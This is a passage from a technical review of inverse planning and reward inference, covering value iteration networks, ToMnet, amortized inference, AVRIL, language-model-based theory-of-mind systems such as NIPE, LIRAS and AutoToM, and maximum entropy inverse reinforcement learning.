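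Their planner is a value iteration network (VIN), a design that Tamar and colleagues published in 2016. On a grid, value iteration updates each square's value using only nearby squares. A convolution, the basic operation of image-processing networks, can therefore evaluate an action across the whole grid at once, with the transition probabilities as its weights. A second operation takes the highest value among the actions at each square. The VIN in this study repeats these two operations ten times to imitate ten sweeps of value iteration. The network learns the weights from data, so if an agent underestimates its chance of slipping, the weights can come to reflect the agent's belief instead of the true probability.

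Every operation in a VIN is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust either the weights or the rewards until the network's output matches the observed actions. Adjusting the weights while holding the rewards fixed teaches the network how the agent plans. Adjusting the rewards while holding the weights fixed gives an estimate of what the agent wants. Learning both from nothing fails, because an agent that maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that minimizes its negative, and Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behavior alone can never separate preferences from biases. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the agent plans in the same way in all similar environments, and each of their two algorithms adds an assumption of its own:

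- Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- Algorithm 2 assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, uses that network for a first estimate of the rewards, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

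The tests used random 14 by 14 gridworlds, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The observer had 8,000 demonstrations, each an agent's full policy for one gridworld. Algorithm 1 was given the rewards for 7,000 of them, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 was given no rewards, but it could simulate another 7,000 policies of an optimal agent.

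The six kinds of agent were an optimal one, a myopic one, a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The overconfident agent exaggerated the chance that an action would have its most likely result, and the underconfident agent understated it. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule. To score an observer, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the rewards it inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

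They compared their algorithms with the same network trained on an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, and with an exact planner, which is a differentiable form of value iteration that learns nothing about the agent. The table's last column gives their overall averages, and the other two columns average their results for the individual agents.

| Observer's planner | Six noise-free agents | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
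|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann-rational agent | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

The main text of the paper compares the exact planner with the learned ones on only one agent, the optimal one without noise. The exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and Algorithm 1 recovered 86.9%. Since the exact planner's assumptions fit this agent, the gap of 11 points shows how much accuracy is lost when a network merely approximates value iteration. Having to learn the planner from the agent's own behavior added almost nothing to the loss, because the network trained on an optimal agent scored only 87.3%. (For Algorithm 2, the text gives 86.2%. The appendix lists that figure under a variant that alternates between adjusting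 the planner and adjusting the rewards. The version that adjusts both together, which the paper elsewhere calls the original Algorithm 2, scored 88.5%. Either figure leads to the same conclusion.)

Averaged over all twelve agents, Algorithm 1 did about 10 points better than the network with a Boltzmann assumption, so the benefit of learning the biases was roughly as large as this loss from approximation. Algorithm 1 also beat the exact planner by almost 18 points. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss "dwarfed" the benefit, but their averages do not support so strong a statement.

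But the exact planner lost those 18 points to random noise, so they do not measure the value of learning systematic biases. It outscored Algorithm 1 on all six noise-free agents, although five of them had biases that it did not model. On an unbiased agent that chose by the Boltzmann rule, it fell to 8.7%. The cause was apparently an assumption of almost perfect choices, since the network trained on an optimal agent failed in the same cases. An exact planner with an adjustable noise level might have avoided much of this loss, but Shah and colleagues did not test one. The clearest evidence that learning biases helps comes from the noisy Naive and Sophisticated agents. Algorithm 1 scored about 99% on them, compared with about 76% for the same network with a Boltzmann assumption.

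The scoring was also lenient. Shah and colleagues point out that once an observer has identified the best square, it can earn nearly the full reward by going there and staying, even if it has misunderstood the agent in other ways.

Judging such methods by their predictions can be misleading. In the appendix, the method that best predicted the agents' actions after the walls had moved learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. It adjusted the planner and rewards together without the initial training on an optimal agent, and recovered only 2.6% of the reward. It predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions correctly, compared with 62% for Algorithm 1 and 26% for the exact planner, which recovered 98.1% of the reward. Accuracy is a rough measure here because several actions are often equally good.

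Once the planner has been trained, each inference still takes many passes through the network while gradient descent adjusts the rewards of all 196 squares. The observer no longer has to list hypotheses, but it gets only one best set of rewards, with no indication of how well others would fit. The training data is even harder to obtain. A computer can easily simulate 7,000 complete policies with known rewards and one consistent bias, but nobody could collect them from a person. All the gridworlds also came from the same random generator. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks, in which case a planner learned from one kind of task could be misleading in another.

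### From behavior to an answer in one pass

In the three-by-three maze, an observer who sees the person step left assigns a probability of 0.88 to the bakery being the goal. A network can learn this answer from simulated examples. For each example, the researcher picks one of the two goals at random and simulates a first step toward it, and the network is trained to estimate the goal from the step. The bakery is the goal in 88% of the examples that begin with a step left, so training pushes the network's estimate for that step toward 0.88.

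Each simulated person has only one goal, so each training example needs only one planning run, which can save a lot of computation. On the 14 by 14 restaurant map, planning for all 14 million hypotheses took nearly five days. Simulating 100,000 walkers drawn from those hypotheses would take less than an hour. Training the network would take additional time, but it could then interpret a new walk in a fraction of a second. This comparison doesn't show how many examples the network would need to be accurate.

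The disadvantage is that the assumptions behind the training examples become part of the network. If the real person has a β of 2 instead of 1, the right answer in the maze is 0.98. An observer with a planner can change β and recalculate, while the network needs more training on new examples.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict how agents behave in 11 by 11 gridworlds. One part of ToMnet condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that represents its character. A second part does the same for the current episode to represent the agent's state of mind. A third part combines the two to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. The network's weights act as a prior because they reflect what the training agents had in common, and the numbers for a particular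 agent act as a posterior.

In one experiment, the agents planned by value iteration, and a fifth of them received a large penalty for each step. ToMnet could distinguish the two groups from a single episode. It predicted that an agent that had taken a detour to reach an orange object would do so again, and that an agent that had taken the nearest object would probably take the nearest one next time.

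Other experiments used agents trained by reinforcement learning, so nobody had written their errors by hand. Some were blind, some saw only a five-by-five window and had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of them and then predicted the behavior of 120 new ones. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that followed walls in opposite directions, a division Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about. A trained network can therefore learn a systematic pattern that its designers did not specify, at least in a small world with many examples.

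ToMnet also learned to predict behavior based on false beliefs. In these tests, an agent saw the object it wanted but had to reach a subgoal before returning for it. Sometimes the objects swapped places in the meantime. ToMnet had access to the whole grid, but it predicted that the agent would still head for the old location if the swap happened out of the agent's sight. It did this even when its training data contained no swaps, although it overestimated the effect of changes the agent could not see. To make ToMnet state an agent's beliefs explicitly, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on beliefs that the simulated agents reported from their own networks. They expected this would not scale, partly because people's beliefs are much harder to access.

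ToMnet predicted agents better when it had trained on similar ones. In a test with agents that moved at random, a network trained on agents with one strong habit, such as always going left, made worse predictions about erratic agents, and the reverse was also true. Training on a mixture of both kinds largely solved the problem, but only for those kinds. ToMnet is also limited for value learning because it predicts behavior and does not have to represent rewards. In the simplest tasks, an agent's favorite object was easy to read from the numbers ToMnet used to represent its character, but the results of Shah and colleagues show that good predictions do not guarantee that preferences can be read this way. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, using one network to predict several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers.

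In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) kept the planner but used a network to decide which hypotheses it checks. In their construction game, Alice wants to put two particular blocks out of ten next to each other, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. An observer must judge Bob's intention, which requires working out what Bob thinks Alice wants. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, so there are 90 hypotheses.

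The network proposes a few likely goals, and the planner works out how well each one explains the actions. Six proposals were enough to match the accuracy of checking all 90 hypotheses. Used alone, the network that proposed Alice's goals was right only about 17% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. The network only has to include the right goal among its proposals, because the planner checks them. A ToMnet trained on the same game without a planner did much worse.

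In a driving simulator, nine proposed hypotheses came close to the accuracy of exact inference with 72. Jha and colleagues trained the networks on scenes with three attentive drivers. When they tested them on scenes with a fourth car or one inattentive driver, the method still did much better than both ToMnet and random proposals. Checking proposals with a planner therefore gives some protection when a situation differs from the training data, but it reduces the number of planning runs only by a factor of 8 to 15. Checking also cannot recover a hypothesis that the network never proposes. To create the training data, Jha and colleagues wrote the agents' planners by hand and ran exact inference.

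Amortized inference is most useful when an observer needs answers to a very large number of similar questions. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* uses it to rate possible experiments, which requires simulating many participants and inferring the traits of each. In each experiment, participants click on the branches of a tree to reveal rewards, at a cost of 1 per click, and then choose a path. The observer infers how many steps ahead a participant plans, from one to three, and how many revealed rewards the participant can remember. The network's ranking of the trees closely matched the one from exact inference and took far less computation.

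This network was trained mainly to reproduce exact posteriors, so each training example required inference over all the hypotheses instead of the single planning run in the maze example. The method therefore works only for problems small enough to solve exactly, and the computation needed for exact planning in these trees grows exponentially with the planning horizon. The same hand-written planner also generated both the training and test participants, and it always forgets the oldest rewards first. The tests therefore don't show what the network would infer about a person who forgets in some other way.

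### Fitting values and rewards together

PolicyWalk and similar methods have to compute new values for every set of rewards they try. The alternative is to start with rough guesses for both the rewards and the values and improve them together in one training run, which replaces thousands of planning runs. Training makes the observed actions more probable under the values and brings the values and rewards closer to satisfying the Bellman equation.

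Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this approach to infer false beliefs about how actions work. A person who keeps crashing a simulated spacecraft may be planning well for a spacecraft that handles differently. Reddy and colleagues minimized

−Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum covers the observed actions and is small when the values make them probable. In the second sum, δ is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, calculated with the transitions the person believes in. ρ sets how heavily violations of the equation count. The rewards are given, and the unknowns are the values and the person's beliefs. The method usually also needs several tasks with different goals, because with only one task, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain any behavior.

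Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. They tended to play as though gravity were weaker than it was, and under the fitted model, they believed the game was slower than it was. An assistance program then calculated where each key press would have taken the craft under the player's inferred beliefs, and took the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is only indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right, because the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players whatever they believed.

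Reddy and colleagues also inferred rewards, but only for simulated agents in a gridworld. They learned an agent's beliefs from tasks with known rewards and then used those beliefs to infer its rewards in new tasks. This worked much better than assuming the agent's beliefs were true or inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time. They report that leaving the rewards unknown usually makes it too difficult to learn the right beliefs. In the continuous tasks, they used models of belief with at most seven parameters and assumed that the person's beliefs did not change with experience. The model must be fitted again for each new person, but after that the program can assist that person in real time.

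In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) fitted an agent's values and its unknown rewards together. They point out that training a deep network to plan for one set of rewards can take hours, and a sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times. Their method, AVRIL, uses one network to estimate the mean and variance of the reward in each state and another to estimate the agent's values, with a penalty for any inconsistency between the two. Because AVRIL trains both networks only once, they say it is faster than sampling by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples needed.

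Given daily records of intensive care patients' condition and treatment, AVRIL predicted whether doctors would ventilate a patient or give antibiotics at least as accurately as other imitation methods. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average. This is medically sensible, but there was no record of what the doctors valued to compare it with. AVRIL also assumes that the doctors were Boltzmann-rational, so any habitual mistake would appear in the inferred reward as a preference.

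*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) later tested AVRIL on 100 small gridworlds with known rewards and found that it was much too confident about the rewards it inferred. Ranges that should have contained the true reward 90% of the time contained it only 52% of the time. Plans based on AVRIL's average estimate of the rewards earned less than random behavior. AVRIL is overconfident mainly because it fits one set of values, and so one policy, when many sets might explain the behavior.

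Bajgar and colleagues replaced the single set of values with a probability distribution over values. They derived the rewards from the values in one step, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had done with a sampler. In the same gridworlds, their ranges contained the true reward 90% of the time. The method also learned to play the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders from raw images and 20 expert demonstrations per game. Its scores were close to those of a leading imitation method that gives no measure of uncertainty. The estimates are reliable only for states like those in the training data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states that the expert did not visit.

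Researchers can now infer rewards with a measure of uncertainty in environments larger than a small grid, as long as the agent is Boltzmann-rational. The experts in the Atari tests were artificial agents designed to meet this condition. To extend the approach to a biased agent, a researcher needs an equation that links the agent's values to its rewards. Reddy and colleagues had one for agents with false beliefs about dynamics, because they could put the believed transitions into the Bellman equation. Evans and colleagues had written one for hyperbolic discounters, whose values also depend on delay. A network could take the delay as an extra input, though none of these studies tried this. An agent that follows partial plans from a random search would be harder to handle, because its choices depend on where the search happened to stop and no fixed set of values determines them.

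### Where examples of biased agents come from

A network that learns from a population of agents needs a population with the right biases. Researchers have mostly used hand-written models to create these populations. Shah and colleagues created their biased agents by altering value iteration, following Evans and colleagues. Jha and colleagues wrote the model of the inattentive driver, and a planner with a rule for forgetting generated the simulated participants with limited memory. The networks make inference faster, but a researcher still has to think of each bias and write a program to generate training examples of it.

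Agents trained under constraints are one alternative, and the wall-following agents show that they can develop habits nobody designed. However, those agents followed walls because they had a small field of view and no memory in a maze. There is no reason to expect such agents to procrastinate or give in to temptation as people do, unless a researcher builds in the causes of those behaviors.

Data on human behavior is plentiful, but it rarely records what the person wanted. One solution is to study tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues told their players where to land, and Jacob and colleagues could train on millions of chess moves because chess players want to win. Algorithm 1 also requires such tasks. But researchers can't assign a person a preference about smoking, and biases learned from games may not carry over to the decisions that matter most for value learning.

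Researchers could also fit a psychological model to human data and use it to simulate as many people as they need. This works only if the model identifies the biases correctly. In one common experiment, people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. The standard model has learning rates, which determine how far each outcome changes a person's estimate of an option. When researchers fit it to human choices, they typically find that people learn more from good news than from bad, and more from outcomes that confirm their choice. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted the same model to a simulated agent that updated its beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule, and found the same two biases. A Bayesian agent learns less from each new outcome as its evidence accumulates, and this decline can appear as bias when the fitted model has constant learning rates. A network trained on simulations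 from that model would wrongly infer bias in real people who learn well.

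## Language models as sources of hypotheses and likelihoods

A network trained on simulated agents learns only the biases built into the simulation. A large language model, a network trained to predict text, learns from what people have written about their plans, habits and mistakes, and a researcher can describe a new situation to it in ordinary words. Since 2023, researchers have used language models in inverse planning to write the model of the world that the planner needs, propose which goals and beliefs to consider, and estimate how probable an action is under each of them.

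In the formula for the total cost, H × K × |S| × |A| × B, the first factor is the number of hypotheses and the rest is the planning run that each one needs. The three jobs save different things and introduce different errors:

| Job | What it saves | New source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the world model | The researcher's coding time, which the formula leaves out | Rules that run but are wrong |
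| Proposing hypotheses | Most of the hypotheses | The true hypothesis may not be on the list |
| Scoring actions | The planning run | Probabilities that match no known way of planning |

### Writing the world model

Before SIPS could run, a researcher had to write the rules of the game in PDDL. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to do this in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*. They wrote 18 short stories about a game show in which a contestant tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. In some stories, any key opens any door. In others, a key opens only doors of its own color, or only doors of a different color. The rest have no doors and give distances and directions.

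GPT-3.5 translates each story into code, and NIPE discards code that fails to run. NIPE then draws a map that fits the story, finds the shortest route to each trophy with A* search, and computes the probability of each trophy under the Boltzmann rule.

In one story, gold is 2 steps east of the contestant, silver is 3 steps south and bronze is 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. NIPE's prior is inversely proportional to distance, so silver starts with a probability of 0.32 and bronze with 0.19. But a contestant who wanted silver would probably have picked it up after three steps. With β = 1, the four steps raise the probability of bronze to 0.83. People also chose bronze, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored silver when they answered without a planner.

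Across all 18 stories, NIPE's probabilities correlated at 0.93 with the average ratings of 46 participants. The correlation was 0.66 for GPT-4 alone and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 alone, although GPT-3.5 was good enough to do the translation. When keys opened only doors of a different color, GPT-4's correlation with the participants' ratings was close to zero.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* extends the idea to pictures with a system called LIRAS. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight Google model, reads instructions and images of a gridworld, then writes the rules of the world and a description of the agent. In one task, a student looks for lunch on a campus where buildings hide some of the food trucks. In another, an astronaut crosses difficult terrain and can collect packages on the way. The other tasks are variants of Doors, Keys & Gems. The paper compares LIRAS with other systems,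 including o3, a larger OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and a version of LIRAS without the planner, in which Gemini wrote the same world model and then made the judgments itself. The table gives correlations with human judgments.

| Judgment | LIRAS | LIRAS without the planner | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Student's desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
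| Value of packages to the astronaut | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Cost of terrain to the astronaut | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gem, one key per door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gem, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Gem, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gem, keys open doors of another color | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Gem, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

A small language model gained little from a written world model without a planner to run on it. However, o3 had neither a written world model nor a planner, and it still came close to LIRAS or slightly surpassed it in five of the nine rows.

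LIRAS mainly saves coding. It still lists every combination of goals, rewards, costs and initial beliefs, so each further unknown multiplies the number of hypotheses. It also generates new code until the program runs, which is a weak test because a program that lets people walk through buildings can run without errors and still produce wrong inferences about their routes. The researchers reduced this risk by stating such rules and listing the possible actions in the instructions, but someone watching a real person has no such list.

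### Proposing hypotheses

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, used a language model to write the hypotheses. Their first test resembles Beth's walk past the closed noodle shop. A person starts near an open Chinese restaurant, walks far enough to see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, including a preference for Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. At every step, the system called the language model once per hypothesis to estimate the probability of each possible move. Ordinary code then applied Bayes' rule.

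Each hypothesis started with a probability of 5%. By the end, the system assigned 48.4% to the hypothesis that the person liked Japanese food most. GPT-4o alone assigned it 1.2%, or 11.9% when instructed to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back, the system assigned this hypothesis only 0.3%. Its estimates therefore took account of what the person could have known at each point.

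A second study used ten routes and seven language models. With GPT-4o, the system's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with those from an exact Bayesian calculation, and the lowest correlation among the seven models was 0.55. Some smaller models did much worse when they had to apply Bayes' rule themselves, so it was better to use ordinary code even for simple arithmetic.

A grid with ten values for each of three utilities has 1,000 hypotheses, 50 times as many as a language model's list of 20. Each additional unknown makes the grid larger, but the researcher can keep the list the same length. However, Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses on the list. If the true one is missing, the best of the wrong ones may still look convincing. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which would make this error more likely for unusual people.

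A modeler must also choose which unknowns to include. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice. It starts with as few unknowns as possible and considers only the latest moment. If the answer is too uncertain, it tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or one person's view of another's mind, and then looks further back in time. It scores each version by how certain the answer is, minus a small penalty for each unknown.

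In one example from the AutoToM paper, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and she then arranges them in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes only the roses, what she saw and what she believes, and leaves the probability that she thinks they are fresh at 0.5. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the florist's use of them is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

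On five benchmarks, AutoToM with GPT-4o averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone and 83% for a version in which researchers chose the unknowns by hand. When the system did not drop improbable hypotheses early, it used 53% more tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, for about the same accuracy. *AutoToM* reports that the system still sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, estimates likelihoods inaccurately when several hypotheses are similar, or fails to add an important unknown.

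### Scoring actions without a planner

Both of these systems use a language model to estimate likelihoods. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on improving those estimates. It uses MMToM-QA, a benchmark of 600 questions about videos and written descriptions of a simulated person searching an apartment. Each question offers two answers about what the person believes or wants, so there are only two hypotheses to compare. Their likelihoods are hard to estimate because a video covers about 36 actions in an apartment full of containers.

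A large model knows a lot about apartments but not how people behave in this simulator. A small one is cheap to train on simulated examples but has less general knowledge. The researchers trained a small model with 8 billion parameters and used the change in its predictions to correct Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion:

P(a) ∝ P_large(a) × P_trained(a) / P_untrained(a)

If training doubles the probability the small model assigns to the person opening the cabinet, the formula also doubles the large model's probability for that action, then scales all the probabilities to add up to one. The large model needs no further training.

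This method scored 81.3%, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier system and 93.0% for people. The 4.6-point gain over the earlier system depends on the simulated examples. In the same Bayesian procedure, the large model scored 69.4% without the correction, and the trained small model scored 75.7% by itself. Accuracy stayed at about 80% in five settings absent from the training data, including a medieval castle and outer space.

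Zhang and colleagues write the true probability of an action as the language model's estimate plus an error. These errors can build up because the likelihood of a path is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Suppose the estimates favor one of two hypotheses by 10% too much at every step. After 36 actions, the odds would be wrong by a factor of 1.1³⁶, or about 31, and an observer who should be undecided would be 97% sure of the favored hypothesis. If the errors varied at random instead, they would partly cancel out.

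Replacing a small planner with a language model also takes much more computation. By a common rule of thumb, processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ for a model with 405 billion parameters. Planning for one hypothesis on the bare 14 by 14 grid took 147,000 operations. Each item to collect doubles the number of states, but planning takes more operations than processing a single token only once there are about 23 items. A real prompt has hundreds of tokens or more, and the language model must score each new action separately, whereas the planner's policy covers every action the person might take. The language model's advantage is that its computation depends on the length of the description and not on the number of possible states, which nobody could list for a real kitchen.

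Some systems use a simpler measure than a probability. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has to work out which structure a person is trying to build. For each candidate structure, a language model predicts what the person would do, and a second prompt compares the prediction with what the person did. The resulting measure of agreement replaces the likelihood.

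In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) moved the scoring into training. They trained small language models to list several possible goals with probabilities, and rewarded them when the listed goals made the observed actions likely. A planner computed that likelihood in gridworlds, and a language model estimated it in a simulated household. After training, the small models infer goals without these likelihood calculations. The reward also has to include how plausible a goal is, because a model can otherwise score well by proposing that the person wants every object in the house, which makes almost any action likely. This is a form of amortized inference, but it learns from behavior alone, without being told the agents' goals.

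### Language models without inverse planning

A language model that can supply the world model, the hypotheses and the likelihoods might not need the Bayesian framework around them. In October 2026, Liao, Shen and colleagues compared many systems on MMToM-QA in their paper *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* Their own system, PIP-ToM, builds on Bayesian inference with a language model. It keeps a record of what each person saw, did and heard, and a claim about someone's beliefs can draw only on that person's record.

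| System | Belief questions | Goal questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7% | 32.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0% | 49.7% | 73.8% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7% | 69.3% | 83.0% |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 91.0% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| PIP-ToM with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model | 90.3% | 78.0% | 84.2% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% |

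GPT-5.4 alone answered nearly all the belief questions correctly but did no better than chance on the goal questions. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may already be smaller. On two other benchmarks involving several people, GPT-5.4 alone scored 85% and 87%, and PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 scored about 95% on both.

GPT-4, one of the older models, answered only 2.7% of goal questions correctly when the person's belief changed during the search, in tests that Gelpí and colleagues report. Reversing its answers would have given 97%, which suggests that it consistently misread the evidence. Gelpí and colleagues' own system scored 80.4% on the same questions using the same language model.

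It is less clear whether inverse planning itself corrects the misreading. PDDL-Mind translates a story into a checked record of events and of who saw them, and does no inverse planning, yet it beat AutoToM by 16 points on goal questions with the same language model. Record-keeping also has a large effect in PIP-ToM, where it raised accuracy about a character's belief from 22% to 99% in stories where an object moves while the character is away. Liao and colleagues also describe the factors PIP-ToM uses to adjust its scores as heuristic, and its final scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities. The LIRAS results suggest that planning does matter, since a good record of the world did not help Gemini 2.0 Flash without a planner. But Gemini 2.0 Flash is a weaker model, and matching people's degrees of confidence is a harder test than choosing between two answers.

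Reasoning before answering also seems to help. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models that reason at length are more robust than models that do not, based on standard psychological tests and altered versions designed to catch shallow pattern matching.

Helping someone in real time is a different kind of test, because the helper has to guess early and keep revising. In the construction game that Jha and colleagues used, a helper guided by MindZero sped up a simulated person by 23% to 25%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had to answer without extended reasoning to keep them fast, gave no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept switching direction. But with 12 real people doing tasks in a simulated household, Gemini 3 Flash gave a speedup of 23.4% and MindZero 19.7%, a difference well within chance. MindZero used a model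 with only 4 billion parameters, which gave a speedup of just 2.6% before it learned from inverse planning. In this setting, the main benefit of that training was that a small model could do about as well as a large one that didn't have it.

### Which biases came back

Evans and colleagues modeled two systematic errors, false beliefs and time-inconsistent impatience. Only false beliefs have become standard in later work. LIRAS infers what the student thinks is at each food truck, AutoToM adds a belief to its model whenever doing so makes the answer more certain, and half of the questions in MMToM-QA are about beliefs.

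Ying and colleagues state that NIPE's Boltzmann rule does not cover richer forms of approximate rationality, citing work by Evans, Shah and Alanqary as examples. LIRAS still uses the rule two years later. Its language model describes the agent by filling in a form with fields for the agent's possible goals, the costs of actions, what the agent can see, and a single number for how rational it is. If the instructions said that the student was trying to diet but found donuts hard to resist, the form could represent this only as random noise.

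AutoToM has no such form for how the agent chooses, but its search for unknowns has a related limitation. It adds unknowns to make its answer more certain, but an answer can be certain and still wrong. For example, the search could stop at a liking for cigarettes, because that explains a daily smoker's behavior very well. Even if the search continued, it could not add impatience as an unknown.

A language model that assigns probabilities to actions might account for human biases without anyone specifying them. Its training text includes many accounts of people who want to quit smoking and don't, so it could give a high probability to another cigarette under the hypothesis "wants to quit but gives in". Researchers would then avoid the main obstacle Evans and colleagues faced, which was needing a new planner for each bias. But "likes smoking" and "wants to quit but gives in" predict almost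 the same actions, so small errors in the estimated probabilities could change which one a researcher infers. With a hand-written planner, the researcher can at least inspect the assumption that separates the two.

Gelpí and colleagues came closest to such a test. In their last study, an observer infers a coworker's taste in food from four meals. Three of the meals reflect illness or a lack of options, and only one reflects what she likes. The system gave 37% probability to two hypotheses that matched her real tastes, Thai and Indian food, compared with 5% for the language model alone, whose answers were mostly that she liked plain food. The system therefore separated preferences from circumstances. Separating preferences from the person's own errors is harder, because the description of the scene doesn't contain the evidence for an error.

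The benchmarks give researchers little reason to model human biases. A story can establish what a character believes by describing what the character saw, but it cannot as easily establish whether someone who eats a donut wanted it or gave in to temptation. A question without an agreed answer is hard to score. In MMToM-QA, simulated people search for an object without being tempted by anything else.

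Recent work that infers biases has mostly not used language models as the observer. In their driving study, Banerjee and colleagues treated the rewards as known and left inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, infer preferences and errors together. They estimate how much an agent cares about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimate how steeply it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how precisely it chooses, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it acts at random. This joint model predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in others.

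Their discounting is exponential, so it cannot by itself produce a change of mind like Alice's at the door of Donut North, although occasional one-step planning might. The agents they studied are language models rather than people, playing three small games about shared resources in which an ordinary planner can compute the value of every action.

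## Reward learning with no planner in the likelihood

The methods described so far score a hypothesis about a person by predicting what such a person would do, using a planner, a trained network or a language model. Researchers who needed reward functions for robots, and later for language models, started from the same problem but gradually removed planning from the likelihood. In 2008 they still ran a planner every time they adjusted the reward, but by 2017 they could calculate a likelihood by adding up a few dozen numbers.

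Most of the change took place in the denominator of the formula for the probability of a choice. The numerator is the term for the option the person took, and the denominator is the sum of the terms for all the options they could have taken. The numerator is usually easy to calculate, but the denominator may include a term for every route through a city.

### A planning run for every update

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to learn what makes drivers choose a route. They assumed that the probability of a whole path grows exponentially with its reward:

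P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

R(path) is the sum of the rewards along the path. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(R) over every path the driver could have taken.

The Boltzmann rule in earlier sections applies to single actions, and applying it to whole paths can give a different answer. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin on the same road. A driver who applies the rule at each junction takes the shared road half the time and then splits evenly, so those two routes each have a probability of 25% and the third has 50%. Applying the rule to whole paths gives each route a probability of one third.

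To learn the rewards, the observer compares what the drivers did with what the model predicts. If the drivers cover more miles of interstate than predicted, the observer raises the reward for interstate driving. The observer therefore moves toward the best explanation through repeated adjustments and does not have to list hypotheses. But the predicted mileage changes with every adjustment, and recalculating it takes a backward pass from the destination and a forward pass from the start. The backward pass is a soft version of value iteration, which adds up the options at each junction instead of keeping only the best one.

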